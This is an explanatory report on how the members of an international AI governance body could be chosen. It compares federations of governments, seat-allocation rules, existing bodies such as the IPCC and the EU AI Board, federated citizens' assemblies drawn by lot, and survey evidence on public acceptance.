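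The alternative is to draw the selectors by lot first, as the IETF does, and have them choose the members. The selectors can then look for the best candidate for each seat, so the lottery need not make the body less competent if they can recognise competence. Simple eligibility criteria are also less of a problem for selectors, because they only have to judge candidates and a second body can reject their mistakes. Somebody still has to write the rule for who may volunteer, and AI companies would have good reason to lobby over it. But outsiders can check a rule based on public records more easily than a committee's opinion of 400 experts.

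## Federations of delegates

In a federation, each member group chooses its delegates in its own way, and the central body has only the powers its members have given it. One government might send a civil servant, for example, while another holds an election. This divides the power to decide who is eligible among the groups, whereas even a lottery for selectors leaves somebody to write a single rule for who may volunteer.

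Someone first has to decide who counts as a member. This is simple for a treaty between countries but much harder for a federation of "affected communities", because whoever recognises the groups can shape the body before any of them has picked a delegate. Members may also overlap. When governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, its ten founding members included both France and the European Union, so France was represented both directly and through the EU.

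Delegates may be free to use their own judgement or bound by instructions from home. Germany's Bundesrat, through which the states take part in federal lawmaking, binds its delegates strictly. They belong to the state governments, which can recall them at any time, and each state must cast all its votes the same way. Binding delegates protects the interests of those who send them, but a delegate who hears a good argument at a meeting can't act on it without asking her government. This is a serious handicap for a scientific body, where evidence is supposed to change people's minds.

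A federation can also give its members unequal votes. German states have between three and six votes each, so North Rhine-Westphalia, with about 18 million people, has only twice as many votes as Bremen, with about 700,000.

Finally, the members have to agree on which powers to keep for themselves. A small country can accept losing a vote on an advisory opinion. It would want much more influence, or a veto, in a body that could shut down a company on its territory.

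### Sharing out the seats

Suppose three countries with 100 million, 25 million and 4 million people share a board of 17 seats. They could divide the seats equally, in proportion to population, or in proportion to the square root of population:

| Population | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 25 million | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 million | 5 | 1 | 2 |

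Seventeen seats cannot be divided equally among three countries, so under equal shares one country gets one seat fewer than the others. The smallest country still has about 21 times as many seats per person as the largest. Allocating seats by population treats people much more equally, but leaves the smallest country with one delegate, who cannot sit on every committee.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946. He started from the chance that one citizen's vote would decide what her country does. If *n* other people vote independently, and each is as likely to vote yes as no, the chance that they split evenly is about:

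√(2 ÷ π*n*)

A citizen's chance of being decisive at home is about 1 in 12,500 in the largest country and 1 in 2,500 in the smallest, which is five times as high. If the largest country has five times as much power on the board as the smallest, citizens of both have the same influence on the board's decisions. The square roots of 100, 25 and 4 are 10, 5 and 2, which add up to 17.

Citizens of one country follow the same news and share many interests, so their opinions tend to move together, whereas Penrose treated each vote as an independent coin toss. Near-ties in large countries are therefore rarer than he assumed, which is an argument for giving those countries more seats than his rule does. Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for square-root voting in the EU in 2007.

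A country's power can also differ from its share of the seats. If each country's delegates vote together, the largest country, with 10 of the 17 seats, wins every vote that needs a simple majority of nine. If a decision needs 12 votes, the largest country needs one partner, and either of the others will do, so the smallest country has as much power with two seats as the middle one has with five. If a decision needs 13 votes, the smallest country has no power, because its two votes can never change the result. So a federation has to choose its seats and its voting rule together, or let delegates vote as individuals and rely on them to do so.

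### Federations of governments

Governments already use several federated arrangements, for AI and for other technical subjects:

| Body | How members share seats | Who picks the people | How it decides | What members keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | One for each of 27 states | Each government | Consensus if possible, otherwise a simple majority | Enforcement of much of the AI Act |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | One for each of 195 states | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors | Consensus | Climate policy |
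| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 states, 13 of them chosen mainly for their nuclear technology | Each government on the board | Majority, or two-thirds on some matters | Nuclear programmes, subject to inspection agreements |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | One for each country or organisation taking part | Each country or organisation | Gives advice, while the writers settle the text | AI policy |
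| Network of AI safety institutes | One place for each member | Each institute | Agreement among members | Testing and regulation at home |

The AI Board advises the European Commission and helps governments apply the AI Act consistently. *Article 65* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, has each country name a representative for a three-year term, renewable once. Governments must ensure that their representatives have "the relevant competences and powers", but each government judges this for itself. Representatives need authority as well as knowledge because they have to coordinate their national regulators, so a senior official with no technical training could meet the requirement more easily than a brilliant researcher.

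Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), representatives can bring national experts to meetings, but the experts cannot vote. Each country has one vote, so the 14 smallest, with about 12% of the EU's population, could outvote the other 13. Larger countries probably tolerate this because the board mainly gives advice. According to the European Commission, the board had met ten times by 18 November 2026. It has endorsed assessments of two voluntary codes of practice for AI companies.

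The Commission's AI Office has no vote either, but it drafts the agenda, provides the secretariat and chairs the sub-groups. A central office can therefore strongly influence a federation without choosing any of its delegates. The governments began by rotating the chair among themselves. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reports that a plan to elect one had stalled because they could not agree on new rules.

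The IPCC, which assesses climate science, selects people in two stages. Governments first elect a bureau, and only they can nominate candidates for it. Regional groups meet before the vote to try to agree on lists. The IISD reports that at the 2023 election, the rules on regional balance meant each round of voting could change the candidates for the next. A good candidate can therefore lose her chance because someone else from her region has already won.

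The bureau then selects the authors, mainly from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. Under the procedures in IPCC (2018), it can also add experts known through their publications. For the assessment now under way, the IPCC chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees. Nominations make good use of local knowledge, because a government may know of able scientists whom the bureau has never heard of. The government cannot insist that the bureau choose any of them.

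Governments still have considerable power over the pool of candidates. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, explains that a national office, often in the environment ministry, reviews applications and forwards only some of them. Thirteen of the assessment's authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, though only five are Saudi citizens. The IPCC checked all the authors for conflicts of interest, but federated nomination does not keep an industry out. If an AI body used the same rules, some governments would probably nominate employees of their leading AI companies.

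The second route for nominations became important when the United States stopped taking part. From February 2025 the US State Department nominated nobody, and in January 2026 the government announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* describes how an alliance of American universities nominated more than 280 authors instead, which it could do because its members were IPCC observers. Tandon counts 55 authors at American institutions, more than in any other country except Britain, which had 59. The universities' nominations let the IPCC keep American scientists' knowledge, but they could not replace the US government's consent.

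Reaching consensus has proved more of a problem than selection. Governments have disagreed for nearly three years about when to publish the next reports, according to *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026). Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want to spread them into 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options left after a meeting in October. All four put the first report in April or May 2028, and their dates for the last report differ by at most ten months. In December the governments approved a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

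The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, decides by vote, so no single country can block a decision. Its outgoing board chooses 13 members of the next one, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all the member countries elects the other 22, aiming for regional balance. In 2006 the board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, although under the IPCC's rules any one of the three opponents could have prevented this.

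The IAEA allocates seats among countries partly by expertise, but each country can still send a diplomat rather than an expert. An AI body that copied this rule would reserve seats for the United States and China. Without those two countries, the body could do little about most of the leading developers. The rule would also give the countries with the most to lose from strict regulation a permanent say in making it.

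The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, gave governments much less control. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to the panel that advised on the first edition. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers had the final say over the text, so nominees could object but not delay publication. The report appeared in January 2025, 14 months after governments commissioned it. An IPCC assessment usually takes six or seven years, but it is a much bigger job. Governments also find an IPCC assessment harder to disown because they approve its summary line by line.

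The network of safety institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, is the loosest of these federations. Its members run joint tests of AI models and compare methods, but the network cannot tell them what to do. It is probably also the most technically skilled, because most of its members are organisations whose main work is testing models. Foreign ministries would be unlikely to send the same people.

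### Seats for interests and types of expertise

The members of a federation can also be interest groups. The EU's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, looks like such a federation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between small and larger companies. Five organisations have permanent places: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three bodies that write technical standards.

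But the European Commission appointed the other 174 members, from more than 700 applications. It lets them elect their own co-chairs and vote on their own rules, which gives them some independence after appointment. A trade union can apply for a seat but has no right to send a delegate, and the Commission could choose a less troublesome union instead. The forum therefore has the variety of a federation but lacks its main protection against a single selector.

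ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) objects that only 36 of the 174 represent registered non-profits. ECNL works on behalf of such organisations, and one of its staff has a seat. The figure does not prove that commercial interests dominate, because academics count as non-commercial too. But trade associations may register as non-profits, so 36 could overstate the number of seats for public-interest groups.

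Central selection was also slow. ECNL notes that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to name the members, and that the forum therefore missed the work on guidelines for high-risk AI. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to the fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Each government chooses its own member of the AI Board, which first met in September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act took effect. However, governments had officials ready to send, unlike a loose group such as "start-ups".

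Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose dividing representation by type of expertise. They name seven groups:

- technical practitioners
- academic researchers
- democratic representatives
- civil society organisations
- industry
- affected communities
- international partners

They argue that no group's knowledge can replace another's. For instance, a safety test cannot show what it is like to lose a benefit because of a faulty system, and the person who lost it cannot say how to fix the model. The groups would only be consulted on low-risk uses of AI. For high-risk uses, they would share in the decision and could veto it.

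The vetoes are the weakest part of the proposal. If each of the seven groups would approve a sound decision nine times out of ten, and they judged independently, all seven would approve it only 48% of the time. Industry could also veto rules meant to restrain it. The authors acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to identify a community's legitimate representatives. Countries have governments that can name a delegate, but "academic researchers" have no equivalent, so someone at the centre would probably choose for them.

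### What members gain and lose

The main advantage of federation is consent, which a global AI body cannot get from a parliament or a world vote. Governments have less reason to reject the body's decisions if they choose their own delegates and agree in advance on its powers. This gives the body some input legitimacy, but only indirectly, through governments. A delegate from a dictatorship brings only the dictator's consent, and even an elected government may never have asked its voters about AI.

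Federation also removes the single selector whom a company might capture. Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of getting a friendly person chosen by any one selector. If one minister chooses the whole board, the industry has a 20% chance of controlling it. The table shows its chances if 27 governments each choose one delegate and its successes are independent:

| What the industry wants | Delegates it needs | Chance |
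|---|---|---|
| To pass a measure by simple majority | 14 | 0.02% |
| To block a measure that needs two-thirds | 10 | 3% |
| To block a measure that needs consensus | 1 | 99.8% |

A federation is thus very hard for an industry to take over, but very easy to obstruct if it decides by consensus. In reality the same few AI companies lobby in every capital, so they would tend to succeed in several at once. The first two chances are therefore too low and the third slightly too high, but this hardly changes the conclusion. A federated AI body that expects resistance from industry should not decide by consensus.

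*The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) makes a related argument for putting AI infrastructure under a federation of its users. It argues that dispersing power would limit the damage from any one instance of capture and make capture easier to notice and challenge, though it would not prevent it. Funders would get no extra votes. Garrido Merchán concedes that a dominant supplier could still get its way by threatening to withdraw what it provides, and that the makers of advanced chips may currently have no substitute. A country with most of the leading AI companies has similar power over a federation of governments, because it can leave.

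How much competence a board loses when each country chooses one member depends on how evenly expertise is spread across the countries. Suppose again that a board has 15 seats and that there are 400 qualified experts. The best 15 would average 2.17 standard deviations above the typical expert. If 15 countries had about 27 experts each, and each sent its best, the average would fall only to about 2.0. If one country had 260 of the experts and the other 14 had ten each, it would fall to about 1.6. AI expertise is probably distributed more like the second case.

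Those figures also assume that every government tries to send its best expert. A government may reasonably prefer someone who can negotiate, or who knows how its ministries work. Those skills are useful on the AI Board, which has to get 27 sets of national authorities to apply the same law. But a board of negotiators would have to rely on its advisers to judge whether a model's safety test was sound.

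It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a federation's decisions. When the AI Board decides in writing, its rules treat a government's silence as agreement. Its minutes from March 2025 record decisions by consensus and a proposal by "one AI Board representative" to review the rules, without naming the country. Confidentiality may help delegates to compromise. But a voter who disliked a decision would struggle to find out what her own government had done about it, and every government could blame the others. Publishing each country's vote would largely solve this, but it would also lead delegates to make more speeches for the audience at home.

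### Separating experts from governments

Many of these costs arise because the same delegates have to judge evidence and represent governments. A two-body design separates the jobs. Morse and colleagues proposed one for the UN's AI panel before governments settled on its present form:

1. The General Assembly elects 40 countries to an advisory council for three years, with three or four from each region and the rest from anywhere.
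2. The UN Secretary-General's staff propose 15 to 20 experts, and the council approves them.
3. The experts write an annual report.
4. Any country on the council can add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording takes a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40.
5. The council approves the report, by consensus if it can and by a two-thirds majority if it cannot.

Civil aviation already has something similar. A council of 36 countries runs the International Civil Aviation Organization and appoints the members of its technical commission.

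The footnotes are a good idea because they let a government object in public without removing a finding that others accept. The last step is riskier because fourteen countries could vote the report down, and they could use that threat to win changes they lacked the votes to make themselves. A deadline would remove most of this power. For example, if the council had not approved the report within two months, the experts could publish their own text with the footnotes attached.

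The experts could also deadlock, because under the proposal they would have to agree on the annual report by consensus. Morse and colleagues would have them include every credible position, which makes agreement easier, but governments may then receive a list of opinions with no indication of which ones the evidence supports.

Having two bodies is not enough by itself. The IPCC already separates its authors from its governments, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, has no council of governments to supervise it. Oweke thinks this gives the panel wide freedom over its working methods and the form of its reports, but that devising their own procedures while publishing a credible report every year is a lot to ask of 40 experts. Oweke also warns that if a scientific body is completely cut off from governments,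 its findings can become irrelevant to them. The proposal by Morse and colleagues falls between these two arrangements, and seems better than either for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

A regulator could also have two bodies, with experts estimating each risk and a council deciding whether to accept it. The line between the two jobs is not always clear, though. If the evidence suggests that a model has between a 1% and a 10% chance of helping someone make a weapon, experts who report only the higher figure have already made part of the political decision. The council could prevent this by telling them beforehand to report the whole range and setting its own rule for how cautious to be when the range is wide.

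## Federated assemblies drawn by lot

A federation can also choose its delegates by lot, so that no government or organisation decides whom to send. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that citizens' assemblies join to form a *parent assembly*, which draws its members from theirs. For example, two cities with their own assemblies could form a joint one to discuss how both use AI in public services. As far as the researchers know, the hundreds of citizens' assemblies held so far have all been independent of one another.

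Federating assemblies would save work, because organisers would not have to recruit new volunteers for each parent assembly. People could also decide which groups deserve representation by forming assemblies for them, whereas the organisers of an ordinary assembly choose its quotas. Halpern and colleagues think the design could be especially useful for a global assembly, which could grow out of assemblies for countries, regions and worldwide issues.

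### How assemblies join together

Each *child assembly* belongs to one or more parent assemblies, and these links never form a loop. For instance, an assembly of Lyon residents interested in AI could belong both to a federation of Lyon assemblies and to an international federation on AI. At the bottom are *leaf assemblies*, which people sign up for directly. A leaf assembly can represent a place, an issue such as climate change, or a group such as an ethnic minority, and one person can join several.

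Every assembly has the same number of seats, *n*, and its *population* is everyone who has signed up for any leaf assembly beneath it. The draw has to obey the *inheritance rule*, which says that every member of a parent assembly must already sit on one of its child assemblies. It also has three goals:

- *Equal chances*: everyone in a population of *N* people has an *n*/*N* chance of a seat on its assembly.
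- *A fair average*: each child's expected number of seats on the parent assembly is at least its share by population. Someone who belongs to three of the children counts as a third of a person in each.
- *A guaranteed minimum*: in every single draw, each child gets at least its fair share of seats, rounded down to a whole number.

Drawing members by lot from the whole population doesn't guarantee every district a seat. With 50 seats and ten districts of equal size, each district gets five seats on average, but about one draw in 20 leaves at least one district with none.

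The goals cover only people who have signed up. They also don't ensure a balance of age or education, so a federation of cities could meet all three and still consist mostly of graduates. Because seats follow sign-ups, a company could gain seats for a group by getting thousands of employees to join it, much as campaigns in Japan and Germany enlarged the voter list for ICANN's election. Halpern and colleagues suggest building federations from small local groups whose members know one another, which would help keep out fake accounts but not real employees.

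### Three cities and 15 seats

The draw is easiest when the diagram is a tree, in which each assembly has at most one parent and each person joins only one leaf assembly. City assemblies that feed into state assemblies, which feed into a national one, would fit this pattern. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Each leaf assembly draws its *n* members at random from its population.
2. For each parent, calculate every child's fair share of the seats. If the shares are not whole numbers, round them at random, so that each child gets at least its share rounded down and exactly its share on average.
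3. Fill each child's seats by drawing at random from the people who sit on its assembly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next level up.

Suppose three cities with 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 people each have a city assembly of 15 and together form a parent assembly of 15. Their fair shares of the parent assembly are 7.5, 4.5 and 3 seats. Rounding down gives them 7, 4 and 3, which leaves one seat unfilled. A coin toss decides whether the largest or second-largest city gets it.

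| | Largest city | Middle city | Smallest city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of a seat on the city assembly | 30 in a million | 50 in a million | 75 in a million |
| Average seats on the parent assembly | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Chance that a city member moves up | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a seat on the parent assembly | 15 in a million | 15 in a million | 15 in a million |

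People in the largest city are the least likely to get onto their city assembly, but once there they are the most likely to move up. The two effects cancel exactly:

(15 ÷ 500,000) × (7.5 ÷ 15) = 15 ÷ 1,000,000

Residents' chances of being drawn are equal only before the coin toss. If the largest city gets the extra seat, each of its residents has a 16 in a million chance, and each resident of the middle city has about 13.3 in a million. If the largest city loses the toss, the chances are 14 and about 16.7 in a million. Averaged over the two outcomes, the chance is 15 in a million in both cities.

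The same cancellation occurs at every level. If the three cities' federation joined a federation of three million people, its proportional share would be 3.75 of the 15 seats on the new assembly. Each resident's chance would be (15 ÷ 1,000,000) × (3.75 ÷ 15), or 15 in four million, which is an equal share of the larger population. The proof relies on rounding the seats at each level independently of all the other draws.

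Inheritance creates a practical problem that the model leaves out. A person drawn for an international assembly would also have to sit on the national and city assemblies below it. She would arrive with useful experience, but few people with a job or small children could serve on three assemblies at once. The model assumes that nobody refuses, and if many people did, the chances would no longer be equal.

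### When people belong to several assemblies

Drawing assemblies level by level can fail when memberships overlap. Suppose that of 300 people, 100 join only group A, 100 join only group B, and 100 join both. Each group's own assembly has one seat. The parent assembly also has one seat, which each group deserves half the time.

Someone who joined only A has a 1 in 200 chance of A's seat and then a 1 in 2 chance of moving up, or 1 in 400 overall. Someone who joined both groups can move up through either one, so their overall chance is 1 in 200. Everyone should have a 1 in 300 chance. In a longer version of the work, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem can arise with assemblies of any size, and that no method of drawing level by level can always avoid it.

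Their solution is to put everybody into one random order. Each assembly then takes the first *n* people on the list who belong to its population. In the example, whoever comes first out of the 300 gets the parent's seat, so everyone has the same chance, and joining a second group brings no advantage. This ordering automatically satisfies the inheritance rule, because anyone among the first 15 in a population of a million is also among the first 15 in any smaller group she belongs to.

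This common ordering gives equal chances and a fair average in any network whose populations are all large enough to fill an assembly, but it does not guarantee each population a minimum number of seats. In the three-city example, the smallest city would get fewer than its three seats in about 40% of draws, and none in about 3.5%.

Halpern and colleagues also studied a network of regions and topics. Each region has an assembly for every topic, such as climate change or animal rights, and a general assembly that draws on all of them. People belong to one region but can join as many topics as they like. A more complicated algorithm decides which members of each topic assembly are eligible to move up to the general assembly. The more topics a person joins, the less likely she is to be eligible, which offsets her extra routes to the general assembly.

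A theorem guarantees that this algorithm gives equal chances and a fair average, with a minimum at most one seat lower than in the simple hierarchy. It has several conditions:

- Every population is at least four times the size of an assembly.
- At least two people share each combination of memberships that occurs.
- No child accounts for nearly all of its parent's population.
- Each topic has a reasonable mixture of people who joined only that topic and people who joined others too.

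The last two conditions determine how many seats the proof requires. Suppose no child has more than half of its parent's population, and each topic's total is between a quarter and three-quarters of its headcount when people who joined several topics are counted as fractions. The proof then requires at least 16 seats. If a child could have up to 80% of its parent's population, the minimum would rise to 40. The algorithm might still work with fewer seats, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

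Nobody has proved that all three goals are compatible in networks of every shape. To look for counterexamples, the researchers generated 6,400 artificial networks and searched for a suitable lottery on each. Their program starts with one set of assemblies that satisfies inheritance and the guaranteed minimums. It then adds more sets and adjusts the probability of each until the chances are equal and the averages fair, to within a small margin.

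The search found a solution for all but 15 networks, in times ranging from under a tenth of a second to several hours. The program did not finish on those 15, which were all among the 400 most complicated, so they may still have solutions. This is encouraging for anyone designing a federation of moderate size. But the networks were randomly generated, with assemblies of at most 20 seats, and a real federation would keep changing.

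### Letting each group pick its delegate

*Pyramidal Democracy* (Pivato, 2009) proposes a system in which citizens form groups of at least seven people with similar political views. Each group discusses policy and chooses a delegate instead of drawing one by lot. The delegates form groups of their own, which choose delegates to the next tier, and so on up to a parliament. With ten people in each group, a country of 100 million would need seven tiers, including a parliament of 100. Delegates may change their minds during discussion, but the group that sent them can recall them at any time.

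Pivato's main argument is that members of a group can choose whoever is most able, because they know one another well and broadly agree on politics. Each tier repeats this selection. This could help an AI body, since colleagues can often judge a person's technical skill better than voters can. It works less well if people mistake confidence for knowledge, because they would then favour confident members at every tier.

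The pyramid would also filter people by how much time they have. Pivato estimates that the lowest tier would take three or four hours a year, the fourth tier about eight hours a week, and the fifth tier and above a full working week. Low-paid workers and carers might drop out, so he suggests paying delegates in proportion to their usual wages.

Recalls could make the upper tiers unstable. If each group of ten is equally likely to replace its delegate on its own initiative, and each replacement has a 10% chance of causing another one tier up, groups in the sixth tier will change delegates about six times as often as those at the bottom. If the chance is 20%, they will do so 63 times as often. Waiting periods before a recall would reduce this problem but make delegates less accountable.

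Extra tiers can reduce accuracy too. Pivato cites a theorem by Sven Berg and Jacob Paroush about delegates who simply repeat their group's majority view. Suppose 81 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. A direct vote gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If they vote in nine groups of nine, and each group's delegate then casts one vote, the figure falls to about 94%. Pivato replies that real delegates would discuss the question and learn from one another. That is plausible, but the case for the pyramid then depends on how well delegates in the upper tiers discuss the question.

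Pyramidal democracy has been tried more than federated assemblies. Pivato describes the participatory planning used in Porto Alegre and other Brazilian cities as a three-tier version, though with much larger groups. But the rules of pyramidal democracy do not guarantee individuals equal chances or each region a share of seats. Employees of AI companies could form groups, and if they were unusually committed and well informed, they would tend to rise through the pyramid.

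### Adding competence for an AI body

The model of federated assemblies has no competence requirement. That may suit an assembly that makes value judgements, but a regulator or scientific panel would need some way to bring in expertise. Four possible changes would affect the guarantees differently:

| Change | Equal chances | Fair average | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats for an assembly of experts | Lost | Lost for the public | Lost for the public |
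| Entry test before the local draw | Only among those who pass, if seats follow their numbers | Depends on who counts towards a city's share | Depends on who counts towards a city's share |
| Entry test for moving up | Lost | Can fail | Can fail |
| Separate advisers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

An assembly of experts could join the federation like any other child assembly, but its share of seats would depend on its population. If 400 experts joined a federation with a million other people, their proportional share of a 15-seat assembly would be 0.006 of a seat. Reserving five seats for them would give each expert a 1 in 80 chance of being selected, compared with 1 in 100,000 for everyone else. It would also leave the public with ten seats, fewer than the minimum of 14 that the model guarantees.

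A federation made up entirely of expert assemblies would avoid this conflict by leaving out the public. Every expert would then have an equal chance of selection, but a country with only ten experts could not fill an assembly of 15. If 14 such countries formed a joint assembly and federated with a country that had 260 experts, their proportional share would be 5.25 seats between them, and the large country's would be 9.75.

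If people must pass a test before entering the local draw, as in a qualified lottery, someone has to decide whether to allocate seats by each city's whole population or by the number of people who pass. Suppose 5,000 people pass in the largest of the three cities, 6,000 in the middle one and 1,000 in the smallest. If seats are allocated by the number who pass, everyone who passes has an equal chance of being drawn, but the smallest city's average falls from three seats to 1.25. If seats are allocated by population, the smallest city keeps its three seats, but a qualified person there is four times as likely to be drawn as one in the middle city.

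A test for moving up would let anyone serve locally and require competence only at the top. But small local assemblies may not have enough qualified members to promote. If 30% of the public could pass, the three city assemblies would have an average of only 13.5 qualified members in total, too few to fill 15 seats. The largest city would average 4.5, although it is entitled to at least seven seats. City assemblies of 50 would largely solve this problem, but they would cost more to run, and people who could not pass would still have no chance of a seat at the top.

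Separate advisers hold no seats, so they leave all the guarantees intact. But the guarantees cover seats, not influence, and members who depend on an adviser to interpret a safety test may just follow the adviser's opinion. A federated assembly could instead choose the experts who serve on the AI body, much as a randomly drawn committee chooses the IETF's leaders. Ordinary people would then have an equal chance of becoming selectors, and experts would not need an equal chance of a seat. The selectors would still need help distinguishing good experts from those who are merely famous.

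### Later work and trials

The original model covers a single draw in a network that never changes. *Grassroots Federation* (Talmon and Shapiro, 2026) extends it to federations that groups can join or leave and whose assembly members serve fixed terms. Each child must always have at least its minimum number of seats. Over the long run, it must average at least its fair share, and each person must spend the same proportion of time in office. For example, a child with two-thirds of the population would always have at least 66 of 100 seats and average at least 66.7.

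When a seat falls vacant, their method first checks whether any child is below its minimum. If one is, the seat goes to the person from that child who has served least relative to her fair share. Otherwise it goes to the person in the whole population who has served least by the same measure. Talmon and Shapiro drop the inheritance rule, so people can join a parent assembly without sitting on a child assembly first. Members then don't have to serve at several levels at once, but they miss the experience they would have gained on the child assembly.

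They prove that the method meets its long-run goals once the federation stops changing, but leave the question of how quickly it does so to future work. With 15 seats and one-year terms, giving everyone one turn would take about 27 years for 400 experts and about 67,000 years for a million people. The method also breaks ties by a fixed list of names, so it works more like a rota than a lottery. Anyone who knew the list and the service records could predict the next member, and a company could start trying to win her favor early. Breaking ties at random would prevent this.

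*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem and is closer to practical use. It describes organisers in Germany who wanted to send 20,000 invitations to no more than 80 towns while giving every resident an equal chance of receiving one. German towns keep the population registers, and each must approve a request for addresses. The organisers could not simply send 250 letters to each of 80 towns, because some towns have too few people and many are reluctant to release more than about 10% of their residents' addresses. To keep residents' chances equal, a town that can take only 50 letters must be selected five times as often as an equally large town that can take 250.

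The researchers developed algorithms that meet all these requirements, tested them on data from Germany's national assembly on nutrition, and plan to use them with a non-profit that organises assemblies. But the towns in this scheme only supply addresses. They have no assemblies of their own and no guaranteed seats.

The 2024 version of the work says that one barrier to federated assemblies is that somebody has to set up, run and pay for them. It suggests using software that runs on members' own phones without a central operator. Shapiro is now helping to lead a project at the London School of Economics (LSE) to build such software for member-owned cooperatives. According to LSE's *Governance and Federation workstream*, local delivery cooperatives could join others in their region or industry and choose representative assemblies by lot.

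The mathematics is published, but the project still has to build the governance and federation software. LSE's *The Grassroots Project* reports demonstrations of other parts of the system with groups of six or seven people, but no pilots with real members. Cooperatives would be a good place to test whether people accept the draws and turn up to serve. They would be a weaker test of how the system would work for an AI body, because cooperative members would mostly decide on matters they know from their own work, such as prices and budgets.

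## How the public judges different selection methods

Even a well-designed selection method is of limited use if people reject the body it produces. Researchers study acceptance mainly through *survey experiments*. Participants read one of several versions of a short account of a decision, which differ in some feature, such as who decided. They then say how fair the process was, or how willing they would be to accept the result. Because researchers assign the versions at random, differences in the answers should come from the feature that varied.

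*The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2017) reports a study in Norway that varied who the decision-makers were, how they got their positions and what they decided. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves, and from experts. Their acceptance also depended on whether they liked the decision. It would be hard to find members for an AI body who are both experts and like the public, because people who can check a safety test are not much like everyone else.

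### Independent experts

In 2017, 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania took part in an experiment on how much power experts should have. Each person compared two ways of making policy on one of five issues, such as climate change or immigration, and picked the one they preferred. The options differed in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out. The table shows how much more often people chose a process when a committee of independent experts did a job instead of elected politicians:

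| Job | All five issues | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | 9 points | 18 points |
| Making the final decision | No clear difference | 7.5 points |
| Carrying it out | 9 points | 18 points |

People welcomed expert involvement before and after a decision, but they preferred experts to make the decision itself only on climate change. Letting a referendum decide instead of parliament made a process about five points more popular.

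It is unclear whether people would treat AI like climate change. They may not favor experts more just because a subject is technical. Support for experts on security and counter-terrorism, also a technical subject, was not clearly stronger than on immigration. The word "independent" may also have mattered a great deal. Respondents could imagine any experts they liked, and nothing they read mentioned the experts' jobs or research grants. People might be less supportive of an AI panel whose members had well-known ties to the industry.

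### Citizens who seem "like me"

Citizens chosen by lot can claim to resemble the public, though not to have expertise. In March 2019, 49 people in Northern Ireland spent a day discussing whether it should stay in the United Kingdom. In a survey later that year, 1,018 other people were given a description of this assembly and rated how similar its members were to them. They gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Each extra point of perceived similarity was associated with about 0.65 points more support for advisory assemblies in general. It was also associated with 0.57 points more willingness to accept this assembly's conclusion, after adjusting for people's own views on the question.

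The survey did not vary how similar the assembly's members were to respondents, so people who already liked the idea of an assembly may have described its members more generously. Northern Ireland had also been without a devolved government for more than two years, which probably lowered the politicians' scores. But respondents did not want an assembly made up only of people like themselves. Unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated the importance of including unionists at 7.9. The rating for including politicians was only 4.3.

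An experiment in the Republic of Ireland in late 2022 varied how closely a citizens' assembly resembled the public. The 1,308 participants read about a decision by parliament, which in most cases had received advice from such an assembly. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised ratings of fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations. If graduates were overrepresented by five percentage points, the gain in fairness fell by about half and the gain in acceptance by about 70%. Both gains disappeared if people who disagreed with the participant about the policy at the outset were overrepresented by 20 points.

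Five percentage points is a small difference, equal to two people on a panel of 40. If the public were evenly divided on an issue, a purely random panel of that size would have at least two too many people on one side about 64% of the time. Quotas can correct such imbalances in education, but they can't reliably do so for opinions.

The experiment told people exactly how biased a panel's membership was, but in practice the public may never find out. Irish media, for example, paid little attention to the surplus of middle-class and highly educated members in the country's 2016–18 assembly. Organisers who publish a panel's full composition may therefore lose some support.

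### Advising or deciding

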